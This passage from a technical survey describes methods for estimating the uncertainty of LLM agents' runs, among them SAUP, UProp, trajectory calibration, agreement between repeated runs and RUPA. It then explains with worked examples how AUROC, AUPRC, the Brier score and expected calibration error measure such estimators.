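A learned version uses a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state changes from step to step with fixed probabilities and affects which observations are likely. Here the state is whether the agent is on course, moderately off course or far off course, and the observations are the two distances. The model is fitted to training runs in which people have labelled the states. It then estimates the state at each step of a new run, and that estimate determines the step's weight.

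Zhao and colleagues tested SAUP on HotpotQA, StrategyQA and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. The agents ran on Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o. They compared SAUP with five methods for single answers, including token likelihood, how much sampled answers differ in meaning, and the model's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be true.

The published version of *Uncertainty Propagation on LLM Agent* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeats the reported AUROC gain of "up to 20%", which is in percentage points. It matches the rise on StrategyQA with Llama 3 70B from 0.610 for the best baseline to 0.809 for the simple form of SAUP, a relative gain of 33%. The learned form reached 0.783. Its smallest gain was 0.6 points, on HotpotQA with GPT-4o, where a plain mean over the steps scored slightly higher (0.781 against 0.778).

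The source of the improvement differed between datasets. On HotpotQA with Llama 3 70B, the same uncertainty measure had an AUROC of 0.635 on the final step alone, 0.728 with an unweighted root mean square over all steps, and 0.755 with learned weights, so most of the gain came from using all the steps. On StrategyQA the figures were 0.557, 0.629 and 0.783, so most of the gain came from the weights.

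SAUP adds only the small model's distance calculations at each step, with no extra runs or calls to the agent's model. The learned form also needs the hand-labelled states, which Zhao and colleagues describe as costly and error-prone.

### UProp: separating new uncertainty from inherited uncertainty

An agent can be certain of its current decision only because it has already committed itself to a doubtful one. Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, split the uncertainty of a decision accordingly:

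$$H(a_t \mid x) = \underbrace{H(a_t \mid a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, x)}_{\text{current decision}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{t-1} I(a_t; a_i \mid a_{i+1}, \dots, a_{t-1}, x)}_{\text{inherited}}.$$

Here $x$ is the task and $a_t$ is the decision at step $t$. The entropy $H$ measures how widely a distribution is spread. It is zero if one outcome is certain and one bit if two outcomes are equally likely. The mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing one decision reduces the entropy of another.

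Suppose the airline agent is equally likely to conclude at step 2 that the ticket can or can't be cancelled, and at step 3 it always tells the customer what it concluded. Once the agent has reached its conclusion, the message is certain, so step 3's own uncertainty is zero. But before step 2, either message was equally likely, so step 3 inherits one bit of uncertainty from step 2. A score based only on the token probabilities at step 3 would leave out that bit and give complete confidence.

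Computing the inherited part exactly would require following every possible earlier decision, and their number grows exponentially with the length of the run. Duan and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

- At each step, the model generates ten candidate decisions. The agent carries out one of them, chosen at random, and continues in this way until the run ends.
- The candidates' probabilities give the uncertainty of the current decision.
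- The inherited part depends on how much the candidates at earlier steps differed from the decision that the agent carried out. This assumes that similar decisions lead to similar next steps.
- The whole procedure produces ten runs. The final score averages over those that end in the answer under assessment.

Duan and colleagues use approximate string matching to measure how much decisions differ. This method is weak for agents because similar-looking commands can have different effects.

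Because the sum of both kinds of uncertainty grows with the number of steps, Duan and colleagues divide it by a correction for length. Write $u_t$ for the uncertainty of the current decision and $e_t$ for the inherited uncertainty. The score of one sampled run is then

$$\frac{\sum_t (u_t + e_t)}{\sum_t (1 + e_t/u_t)} = \frac{\sum_t w_t u_t}{\sum_t w_t}, \qquad w_t = 1 + \frac{e_t}{u_t}.$$

The right-hand side shows that UProp is also a weighted mean of step uncertainties, in which inherited uncertainty affects only the weights. Oddly, a step with little uncertainty of its own can therefore make the run look safer by inheriting a lot. Suppose step 1 has an uncertainty of 0.5 and inherits nothing, while step 2 has 0.1 of its own and inherits 0.4. The plain mean of their own uncertainties is 0.3, but the UProp score is only 0.17 because step 2 gets five times the weight of step 1.

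The inherited part still helped in tests. On AgentBench-OS, where agents carry out tasks in a Linux system, removing it lowered AUROC by 4.4 to 6.7 points, depending on the model. Removing the uncertainty of the current decision lowered AUROC by 1.1 to 7.4 points.

Duan and colleagues compared UProp with seven single-answer methods, whose scores they averaged over the steps, on five models including GPT-4.1 Nano and DeepSeek-V3. They report that UProp improved AUROC on AgentBench-OS by 2.3 to 9.2%, again in percentage points. UProp averaged 0.771 over the five models, compared with 0.748 for the best baseline and 0.679 for the worst. The relevant figure is the gain over the best baseline, which is 2.3 points, or 3.1% in relative terms. On StrategyQA, the gains were 3.5 to 11 points. The paper also used HotpotQA.

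UProp takes far more computation than SAUP. For a five-step task, ten runs with ten candidates per step require the agent to generate 500 decisions and carry out 50, while an ordinary run generates and carries out five. The baselines used the same samples, so the comparison was fair, but an operator with only one run can't use UProp.

### Learning from past runs

Instead of choosing a rule in advance, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, learn one from runs with known outcomes. Their method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration, first turns the token log-probabilities of a run into 48 numbers, or features. These fall into four groups:

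- how confidence changes from one step to the next;
- how much it fluctuates within a step;
- its values at the first and last steps;
- the structure of the run, such as the number of steps and tokens.

A logistic regression then computes the probability of success,

$$c = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b)}},$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ contains the 48 features and training sets the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$. One version keeps all the features but penalizes large weights. The other sets many weights to exactly zero, which leaves a smaller set of features. Zhang, Xiong and Wu chose such a simple model because labelled runs are scarce. With 100 to 400 runs of SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, it had lower and more stable errors than neural networks.

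The full test covered eight benchmarks. The smaller version raised AUROC from 0.699 for the best untrained baseline to 0.752 on SimpleQA, and from 0.649 to 0.706 on GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of very hard expert questions, the main effect was on calibration. The average gap between confidence and success rate was 0.656 for verbalized confidence and 0.031 for the trained calibrator, while AUROC rose only from 0.614 to 0.644. The calibrator largely corrected the agent's overconfidence, but it was not much better at distinguishing successful runs from failed ones.

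A calibrator can keep its ability to rank runs on a new benchmark and still give badly wrong probabilities. When Zhang, Xiong and Wu trained a calibrator on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and tested it on Humanity's Last Exam, its AUROC was 0.645, about the same as when they trained on Humanity's Last Exam itself. But its calibration error was 0.504, compared with 0.031 for direct training. SimpleQA and HotpotQA have more similar questions, and a calibrator trained on SimpleQA did slightly better on HotpotQA than one trained on HotpotQA itself.

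They also trained a general calibrator on seven benchmarks and tested it on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants. The general calibrator had a lower calibration error than one trained on GAIA (0.118 against 0.142), but also a lower AUROC (0.647 against 0.686).

The method makes no extra model calls during use and takes almost no computation, but it needs access to token probabilities and a set of runs labeled as correct or incorrect. In these experiments another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, labeled the runs, and it agreed with human experts in 90 to 95% of the cases they checked.

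### Agreement between repeated runs

An operator without access to token probabilities can run the same task several times and measure how well the runs agree. Bouchard and Chauhan compare one reference run with $m = 3$ further runs and define agreement in several ways.

The simplest method compares the final messages from several runs of the same task. A language model trained to recognize contradictions estimates how likely each pair of messages is to conflict, and the confidence score is one minus the average of these probabilities. This method carries over directly from single answers, but an agent's final message is often only its own account of what it did. Two runs can both end with "Your ticket is cancelled" even if only one of them cancelled it.

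Other scores compare the actions. Let $S$ be the set of action types in the reference run, such as looking up a record or messaging the customer, and let $\sigma$ be the same actions in order. The agreement in the set of actions and in their order is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{|S \cap S_j|}{|S \cup S_j|} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{\text{ED}(\sigma, \sigma_j)}{\max(T, T_j)},$$

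where $\text{ED}$ is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into the other, and $T$ and $T_j$ are the lengths of the runs.

Suppose the reference run looks up the reservation, messages the customer and cancels the ticket. A repeat run that does the same but looks up the reservation again before cancelling has a set agreement of 1 and an order agreement of 0.75. The extra lookup is probably harmless, so the set score is more sensible here. But both scores ignore an action's details, so two runs that cancel different reservations would count as identical.

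Bouchard and Chauhan capture such differences by having a separate model, Gemini Flash-Lite, read the transcripts of the reference run and each repeat and decide whether the two runs reached the same outcome. The confidence score is the share of repeats that did. The model isn't given the benchmark's hidden instructions or the mark. They checked its decisions against the final databases for 1,365 pairs of runs. 88% of the pairs it called equivalent were equivalent, and it found 93% of all equivalent pairs.

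The main expense is the additional runs. With $m = 3$, the agent does the task four times, while the judge's three calls add about $0.002 per task. Comparing actions needs no further calls. Repeated runs also require a test environment that the operator can reset.

Agreement also doesn't guarantee success, because if an agent misreads the policy in the same way every time, its runs will agree perfectly. Disagreement may come from the customer, since these experiments simulated the customer afresh in each repeat. The scores therefore measure the variability of the agent and the customer together.

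### Asking the model about its own run

The model can instead read the finished transcript and estimate whether the run succeeded, which takes one extra call. Bouchard and Chauhan do this in two ways. In one, the model answers "True" or "False", and the confidence is the probability of the token "True". In the other, it answers "Yes" or "No" and states how likely its answer is to be right, so a "No" with 80% means a confidence of 20%. The transcript stops at the agent's last action, so the model can't rely on a later message from the customer saying that everything is fine.

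*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) splits the claim that the agent succeeded into smaller claims, estimates confidence in each from evidence in the transcript, and combines the results. For the airline task, the smaller claims might be that the agent found the right reservation, that the customer booked within 24 hours, and that the customer agreed to cancel. The method needs only one run and no training data or token probabilities. In the paper's tests, the gains came from scoring and combining the smaller claims rather than from splitting alone.

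Agentic UQ, the method of Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, collects confidence estimates during the run and uses them to change what the agent does. At every step, the model outputs a confidence score and the reasons for any uncertainty, and both stay in the agent's memory. In the airline example, the note "0.40, the timestamp has no time zone" would still be in memory when the model prepares to send the command.

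If the confidence falls below a threshold, the agent reconsiders before acting. It generates three new proposals that address the stated doubt, and scores each action $a$ by

$$S(a) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3} \hat{c}_k\,\mathbb{1}[a_k \equiv a],$$

where $\hat{c}_k$ is the confidence stated for proposal $a_k$, and the indicator is 1 if that proposal means the same as $a$ and 0 otherwise. If two proposals are to check the time zone, with confidences of 0.8 and 0.7, and one is to cancel at once, with 0.95, then checking wins by 0.50 to 0.32. An agent that normally keeps only its last few steps in memory can also load the full history and try again if the best score is still too low.

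Agentic UQ raised the success rate from the plain ReAct agent's 63.6% to 74.3% on ALFWorld, and from 29.3% to 42.9% on WebShop. AUROC with the last-step rule rose by 5.5 points on ALFWorld and 2.5 on WebShop. These AUROC gains are not directly comparable with those of SAUP or UProp, which score runs without changing them. Agentic UQ changes which runs succeed, so its AUROC is computed on a different set of runs from the baseline's.

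Reflection usually raised the agent's confidence, often by more in runs that later failed than in runs that succeeded. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues explain that successful runs tend to start with high confidence, while in hopeless cases reflection can make the agent become confident in a false plan. A high score after reflection may therefore be less reliable than the same score without it.

The amount of computation depends on the confidence threshold, because each step below it needs at least three extra calls and steps above it need none. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues found the best balance at a threshold of about 0.9. At 0.95, the number of calls rose steeply with little further improvement, because the agent began to check trivial steps.

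### Several agents

In a system of several agents, one agent's error can reach others through its messages. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, treat every message as a node in a graph, with a link from each message to the later ones that use it. The probability that message $v$ is wrong is

$$r_v = 1 - (1 - u_v)\prod_{p}(1 - \alpha_{pv}\,r_p).$$

Here $u_v$ is the probability that the agent makes a new error, $r_p$ is the probability that an earlier message $p$ is wrong, and $\alpha_{pv}$ is the probability that the agent accepts $p$ if it is wrong. The agent's message is right only if the agent makes no new error and accepts no wrong earlier message.

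Liu and colleagues give an example with a school mathematics problem. Four painters work 3/8 of a day, every day for three weeks, and the question is how many hours each of them worked. The answer is 189, but two of three agents wrongly divided this by four. A fourth agent, which had to combine the answers, followed them and was 90% confident. The wrong messages had error probabilities of 0.20 and 0.30, and the fourth agent put its acceptance of each at 0.90. The correct message had an error probability of 0.05 and an acceptance of 0.30. The formula gives

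$$r = 1 - 0.90 \times 0.82 \times 0.73 \times 0.985 = 0.469,$$

so the estimated risk of error rises from 10% to 47%.

The formula assumes that errors reach the agent independently. In this example they probably didn't, since two agents made the same mistake. If one misunderstanding affects several messages, multiplying counts it more than once and overstates the risk.

The agents supply the acceptance values by reporting how much they relied on each message. When the earlier message was wrong, agents repeated the error in 5% of cases at the lowest reported reliance and 97% at the highest. But setting every acceptance value to 1 lowered AUROC by at most 4.4 points with Qwen3-8B, and usually by less than one point, so most of the benefit came from the links between messages.

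Liu and colleagues tested four-agent systems on mathematics, medical questions and programming. They added their formula to two existing scores, token probability and verbalized confidence. The median relative gain in AUROC for final answers was 7.32%, which would raise a baseline of 0.60 to about 0.644. For intermediate messages, the average relative gain was 6.10%. The method needs only one run of the system and no training.

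### Links between distant steps

Even with a single agent, a step may depend more on a much earlier one than on the step just before it. *From Sequence to Structure* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, August 2026) introduced Relational Uncertainty Propagation for Agents (RUPA) to account for this. RUPA links steps by seven kinds of relation: direct succession, the latest message from the user or environment, repetition of an earlier action, continuation of an earlier line of reasoning, alternative attempts, feedback that reports a failure, and closeness to the original goal.

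For the first six relations, the link from step $i$ to step $t$ has the weight

$$w_{it} = \rho_{it}\,r_{it}\,0.8^{\,\text{age}(i,t)-1},$$

where $\rho_{it}$ is the estimated reliability of that kind of relation, $r_{it}$ is its strength, and the last factor reduces the influence of older steps. Repetition has a strength of 0.95 and failure feedback 0.85, but direct succession only 0.35. With equal reliability, a repeated action from two steps ago therefore counts about twice as much as the step just before. The seventh relation has no weight of its own. It adds uncertainty when a step has little to do with the original task.

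RUPA uses these weights to average the uncertainty of the linked steps, then combines the result 70 to 30 with a running average of all earlier uncertainty. It then adds the current step's uncertainty, which comes from token probabilities. An agent that keeps repeating a failed command therefore accumulates uncertainty even if it writes each attempt with full confidence.

Ma and colleagues tested six open models on τ²-bench, GAIA and Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. The baselines included versions of SAUP and UProp. RUPA had the highest average AUROC for every model, beating the best baseline by 1.0 to 4.8 points. For MiniMax-M2.7, its average AUROC was 0.718, compared with 0.694 for the best baseline.

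The averages hide some large differences. With GPT-OSS-120B on τ²-bench, UProp reached 0.716 and RUPA only 0.577. For the same model on Terminal-Bench 2, RUPA's AUROC was 0.500, no better than chance. The links themselves seem to matter. When Ma and colleagues replaced them with random ones for MiniMax-M2.7, AUROC fell to 0.681, about the same as with no graph (0.678).

RUPA needs token probabilities and a small model that compares the meaning of steps, but no extra runs. Ma and colleagues also used RUPA to choose between candidate actions, which requires extra calls at every step. When Qwen3.5-27B always took the candidate with the lowest uncertainty, it solved 21.3% of Terminal-Bench 2 tasks, compared with 10.5% when it chose at random.

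## What does AUROC measure, and how is it calculated?

Most comparisons of uncertainty estimators use AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful run has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failed run. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Comparing pairs of runs gives the same number as measuring the area under that curve, and an example with eight runs can show why.

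Suppose five runs succeed, with confidence scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.55, and three fail, with scores of 0.85, 0.60 and 0.40.

### Counting pairs

Five successes and three failures make 15 success-failure pairs. A pair counts as 1 point if the success has the higher score, half a point if the scores are tied, and 0 if the failure has the higher score.

| Success | Against 0.85 | Against 0.60 | Against 0.40 | Points |
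|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.60 | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The total is 10.5 points out of 15, so AUROC is 0.70. In general, with success scores $s_1, \dots, s_m$ and failure scores $f_1, \dots, f_n$,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\mathbb{1}[s_i > f_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[s_i = f_j]\right),$$

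where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

The double sum, 10.5 in the example, is the Mann-Whitney statistic $U$, which statisticians use to test whether values in one group tend to be larger than values in another. AUROC is therefore $U/mn$. A quicker way to compute $U$ is to rank all eight scores from lowest to highest, giving tied scores the average of their ranks. The five successes have ranks 8, 7, 5, 3.5 and 2, which add up to 25.5. Subtracting the smallest sum that five ranks could have, $1+2+3+4+5 = 15$, leaves 10.5. With 10,000 successes and 10,000 failures, a program can sort 20,000 scores instead of comparing 100 million pairs.

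Ties matter most when scores are coarse, as when a model states only a few round percentages. If the agent in the example reported just "high" for 0.75 or more and "low" for anything less, seven of the 15 pairs would be ties and AUROC would fall to 0.63. *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) reports a smaller effect in radiology. One reader rated 109 brain scans on a five-point scale. Counting pairs gave an AUROC of 0.893, compared with 0.911 for a smooth curve fitted to the same ratings.

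Software may also handle ties differently. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) describes tools that average over tied scores and others that assume the least favourable order. In the example, the least favourable order would give an AUROC of 0.67 and the most favourable 0.73. If an estimator gives every run the same score, averaging gives 0.5, the least favourable order gives 0, and the most favourable gives 1.

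### Sweeping a threshold

Now suppose an operator accepts every run whose confidence is at or above some threshold and sends the rest to a person. The true positive rate is the share of successes that the operator accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of failures that the operator accepts. Lowering the threshold past each score in turn gives these rates:

| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate |
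|---|---|---|
| Above 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0.4 | 0.33 |
| 0.80 | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| 0.60 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| 0.55 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.40 | 1 | 1 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis. It starts at the bottom left, where the operator accepts nothing, and ends at the top right, where the operator accepts everything. Each success moves the curve up by a fifth, and each failure moves it right by a third. A success and a failure are tied at 0.60, so the curve slopes up and to the right there.

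To find the area, divide the plot into three columns, each a third wide. The curve has a height of 0.4 over the first column. Over the second it rises from 0.6 to 0.8, for an average of 0.7, and over the third it has a height of 1. The area is

$$\frac{0.4 + 0.7 + 1}{3} = 0.70.$$

This matches the pair count because each column corresponds to one failure. The curve's average height over a column is the share of successes that rank above that failure, counting a tie as half. Two of the five successes rank above the failure at 0.85, so the average height there is 0.4. Averaging over the columns gives the same result as averaging over all 15 pairs.

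The curve shows the trade-off between accepting successes and accepting failures at different thresholds, which the area alone does not show. At a threshold of 0.90, the operator accepts no failures but only two of the five successes. At 0.55, the operator accepts all five successes but also two of the three failures.

### What the values mean

An AUROC of 1 means that every success has a higher score than every failure, so some threshold separates them perfectly. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, but a score with an AUROC of 0.5 can still be useful. If an agent succeeds when its score is near 0.1 or 0.9 and fails when it is near 0.5, AUROC can be 0.5 even though the score could be used to identify every failure. This happens because AUROC only detects a tendency for success to become more likely as the score rises.

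*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) rates an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.8 as "fair" and 0.9 or more as "excellent", but calls this scale debatable and imprecise. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) rejects such labels because a prediction's usefulness depends on the consequences of mistakes, which AUROC does not include. An AUROC of 0.70 describes how well an estimator ranks pairs made up of one successful run and one failed run. It does not mean that 70% of runs fall on the right side of a threshold.

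Below 0.5, failures tend to have higher scores than successes. The most common innocent explanation is a mix-up of signs. Papers on language models use both confidence and uncertainty, and some treat success as the positive class while others treat failure as positive. Taking uncertainty as one minus confidence, the eight runs give:

| Score | Positive class | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Success | 0.70 |
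| Uncertainty | Failure | 0.70 |
| Confidence | Failure | 0.30 |
| Uncertainty | Success | 0.30 |

AUROC stays the same if we replace confidence with uncertainty and also detect failures instead of successes. Hendrycks and Gimpel point this out, and it holds because a success has higher confidence than a failure exactly when the failure has higher uncertainty. Making only one of these changes turns AUROC into one minus AUROC. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, avoid this problem by defining AUROC directly for uncertainty, as the probability that a correct answer has a lower uncertainty score than an incorrect one.

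An AUROC below 0.5 can also reflect an estimator's actual performance. In Liu and colleagues' tests of multi-agent systems, verbalized confidence from Qwen3-4B had an AUROC of 0.428 on medical questions when the agents worked in sequence, but 0.621 and 0.693 when they were organized in other ways. A sign error would probably have affected all three figures, so the model's confidence was more likely uninformative or slightly misleading when the agents worked in sequence.

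Reversing the score after seeing the result and reporting 0.572 would be a mistake. If researchers could do this, they would never report an AUROC below 0.5, and even random scores would look better than chance on average. A reversal is legitimate only if the researcher decides on it using other runs.

### How AUROC became the standard measure

Engineers developed the ROC curve during the Second World War to assess how well radar detected enemy objects, hence the "receiver" in "receiver operating characteristic". Psychologists then used it to study perception. As Hanley and McNeil recount, Green and Swets showed that the area under the curve equals the probability of a correct choice in an experiment where a person gets two stimuli, one pure noise and the other noise plus a signal, and has to say which is which. Bamber later connected this probability to the Mann-Whitney statistic.

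Hanley and McNeil presented these results to radiologists, using a scan from a healthy patient and one from a sick patient as the two stimuli. They also used the area's connection to the Mann-Whitney statistic to calculate its standard error. Fifteen years later, *The Use of the Area Under the ROC Curve* (Bradley, 1997) investigated the area as a way to compare machine learning algorithms.

Researchers then applied AUROC to uncertainty estimation by treating a model's own correctness as the thing to predict. Hendrycks and Gimpel took classifiers of images, text and speech, used the probability of the chosen class as a confidence score, and used AUROC to measure how well it separated correct from incorrect classifications. Their classifier of handwritten digits gave its wrong answers an average probability of 86%, so the probabilities were poor if taken literally. Its AUROC was still 0.97,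 because correct answers usually had even higher probabilities. Researchers have since applied the same test to language models, where they judge generated answers, and then to agents, where they judge whole runs.

AUROC suits this kind of research partly because it needs no threshold. Comparing estimators by the accuracy of their accept-or-reject decisions would require choosing a threshold for each, and the right threshold depends on the stakes. Accuracy can also be misleadingly high, since accepting every run is 95% accurate if 95% of runs succeed.

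AUROC also works with scores on any scale, calibrated or not, because it depends only on how they rank the runs. A token log-probability of −0.3, a stated confidence of 85% and an agreement of two runs out of three can't be compared directly, but each type of score can be used to rank runs.

AUROC's remaining advantage is that the success rate does not directly affect it. If each success in the example appeared ten times, there would be 50 successes and still three failures. The success rate would rise from 63% to 94%, but AUROC would still be 0.70 (105 points out of 150). Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) confirmed this in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, using simulations with 10,000 cases each. The median AUROC of each simulated classifier and the ranking of the classifiers stayed the same whether positive cases made up 50%,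 10% or 1% of the total.

This holds only if the distribution of scores within each class stays fixed, and a better agent may well change it. Suppose the run that failed with a confidence of 0.40 now succeeds with a confidence of 0.95. Successes rise from five to six, but AUROC falls from 0.70 to 0.63 because the failure that was easiest to recognize is gone. Even with fixed distributions, only the expected AUROC stays the same, and estimates of it become noisier as failures become scarce.

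### When failures are rare

Because AUROC doesn't depend on the success rate, it can't tell an operator how many of the flagged runs will turn out to be failures. That share is the precision. If $\pi$ is the failure rate, $r$ the share of failures that the operator flags (the recall) and $a$ the share of successes that the operator flags by mistake, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)a}.$$

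Suppose a threshold catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of successes. These two rates fix a single point on the ROC curve, but over 1,000 runs the results look very different:

| Failure rate | Failures flagged | Successes flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% |

The problem is worse for someone who only has time to review the most suspicious runs. If 10 of 1,000 runs fail, an estimator might rank 50 successes as most suspicious, then all 10 failures, then the other 940 successes. Each failure ranks as more suspicious than 940 of the 990 successes, so AUROC is about 0.95, but a person who reviews only the top 50 runs will find no failures.

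A precision-recall curve shows this by plotting precision against recall as the threshold changes, here with failure as the positive class. Researchers usually summarize the curve by the area under it, AUPRC, which they often approximate by average precision. Average precision is the precision at the point where each failure is caught, averaged over the failures. In the case of the 50 false alarms, it is only 0.10. Saito and Rehmsmeier recommend these curves for imbalanced data because precision is easy to interpret, since a precision of 0.33 means that one in three flagged cases is real. They argue that people looking at an ROC curve easily misjudge how many false alarms a small false positive rate will produce when negatives far outnumber positives.

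But AUPRC is hard to compare between datasets because it changes with the share of positive cases. On the eight runs, average precision is 0.67. After copying each success ten times, it is 0.39, although the estimator ranks the runs equally well. *A mechanism-guided simulation framework for synthetic tax-risk data* reports that when the share of positive cases in one set of predictions went from 20% to 1%, AUROC stayed near 0.971 while AUPRC fell from 0.916 to 0.670. AUPRC also depends on which class is treated as positive. With success as the positive class instead of failure, average precision on the original eight runs is 0.83.

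The AUPRC of random scores also varies, because it equals the share of positive cases. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (Hermary, Mejri and Aouada, 2026) gives the example of a test in which 90% of cases are positive, so an AUPRC of 0.90 can be pure chance. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and success is the positive class, an AUPRC of 0.90 is therefore no evidence that the uncertainty estimator does better than random scores.

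Comparing AUPRC with the random value only partly corrects for class balance. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments, AUPRC for finding errors was 0.48 on handwritten digits and 0.62 on CIFAR-100, a harder set of photographs. The random values were 0.017 and 0.21, so the improvement over chance was larger on the digits, even though their AUPRC was lower. Richardson and colleagues tried subtracting the random value, dividing by it and rescaling the range. None of these removed the effect of class balance, because the size of that effect depends on the classifier.

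### Does imbalance make precision-recall curves better?

Many papers state that AUPRC is the better measure whenever one class is rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute this. They derive two formulas that show where the measures differ. With failure as the positive class and uncertainty as the score,

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_t[a(t)], \qquad \text{AUPRC} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_t\left[\frac{a(t)}{q(t)}\right].$$

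Here $t$ is the score of a randomly chosen failure, $a(t)$ is the share of successes with a higher score, and $q(t)$ is the share of all runs with a higher score. Dividing by $q(t)$ gives false alarms more weight near the top of the ranking, where $q(t)$ is small.

If four runs ranked from most to least suspicious are a success, a failure, a success and a failure, AUROC is 0.25 and average precision is 0.50. Swapping either the top two runs or the bottom two raises AUROC to 0.50. Average precision rises to 0.75 with the top swap but only to 0.58 with the bottom one. McDermott and colleagues prove that, in general, correcting any wrongly ordered neighbouring pair raises AUROC by the same amount, but raises AUPRC more if the pair is nearer the top.

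The choice between AUROC and AUPRC should depend on which mistakes matter. If a person can review only the ten most suspicious runs each day, errors among the highest uncertainty scores matter most, and AUPRC gives these the most weight. If a missed failure could mean a wrong payment, the failures to worry about are those with low uncertainty scores, which AUPRC weights least. Failures can be equally rare in both situations, so rarity alone should not decide the choice. For comparisons without a particular use in mind, McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC.

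They also warn that AUPRC can favour groups in which positive cases are more common. For agents, the groups might be refunds, which often fail, and address changes, which rarely do. Choosing an estimator by AUPRC would then mostly reward better ranking among refunds. In simulations of two groups with positive rates of 5% and 1%, repeatedly choosing the ranking with the best AUPRC worsened the ranking within the group with the 1% rate, whereas choosing by AUROC improved it in both groups. The evidence from real data is weaker. Across four datasets, the results were mixed where the groups had similar rates, and the effect was mild even where the rates differed more.

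The belief that AUPRC is better when classes are imbalanced has spread partly through careless citation. McDermott and colleagues found 424 papers that make this claim, of which 167 cite no source and another 135 cite only sources that don't make it. The usual citation is a 2006 paper by Davis and Goadrich, which argued that precision-recall curves can be more informative but did not say that the area under them is better for comparing models.

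*VAE-Inf* (2026) repeats the claim, citing Saito and Rehmsmeier, that even a large improvement in identifying rare cases may barely change AUROC. This is true of some improvements but not all. In the earlier example, moving the 50 false alarms below the ten failures would raise AUROC by only 0.05, from 0.95 to 1. But every failure has equal weight in AUROC, so with ten failures, moving one from the bottom of the ranking to the top raises AUROC by about 0.10, however many successes there are.

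Van Calster and colleagues go further and see "no grounds to call AUROC misleading". They argue that critics confuse the rarity of an event with the harm of missing it or of raising a false alarm. They add that AUPRC has no clear interpretation and leaves out true negatives, the negative cases that a model correctly leaves unflagged. In the agent setting, these are the successful runs that nobody has to review, and avoiding those reviews is most of the benefit of a good estimator.

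One compromise is to measure the area under only the left part of the ROC curve, for example up to a false positive rate of 0.1. Richardson and colleagues simulated two classifiers with the same AUROC, one of which was much better at the top of the ranking. The partial area differed between them and, unlike AUPRC, did not change with the class balance. Van Calster and colleagues object that any such limit is arbitrary, because the range of acceptable error rates depends on how common the event is.

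An operator who knows the failure rate can avoid the dispute by applying the precision formula to any point on the ROC curve. At one such point in their simulations, Richardson and colleagues obtained a precision of 0.87 when negative cases outnumbered positive ones 9 to 1, and 0.39 when the ratio was 99 to 1. The calculation requires the curve, or at least the two error rates at the chosen threshold, so an operator can't do it from a paper that reports only the AUROC.

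## What does AUROC leave out, and which measures supply it?

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't show whether they are accurate probabilities. In the AUROC example, which has eight runs with five successes and three failures, replacing every score $c$ with $0.9 + 0.1c$ keeps the order the same, so AUROC stays at 0.70. But the scores now lie between 0.94 and 0.995, and mean confidence rises from 0.71 to 0.97, while the success rate is still 0.625.

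Rescaling does change the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower is better, and rescaling raises it from 0.207 to 0.347. A base-rate forecast, which gives every run a confidence of 0.625, gets 0.234. Someone who needs probabilities should therefore prefer the base-rate forecast to the rescaled scores, even though its AUROC is only 0.5, and prefer the original scores to both.

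### Expected calibration error

The most common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the $N$ runs into $M$ bins by confidence and compares the mean confidence $\bar{c}_m$ in each bin with the success rate $\bar{y}_m$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\bar{y}_m - \bar{c}_m\right|,$$

where $n_m$ is the number of runs in bin $m$. An ECE of 0.10 means that confidence and success rate differ by ten percentage points on average. With ten bins of equal width, the eight rescaled runs all fall into the top bin, and their ECE is $0.97 - 0.625$, or about 0.35.

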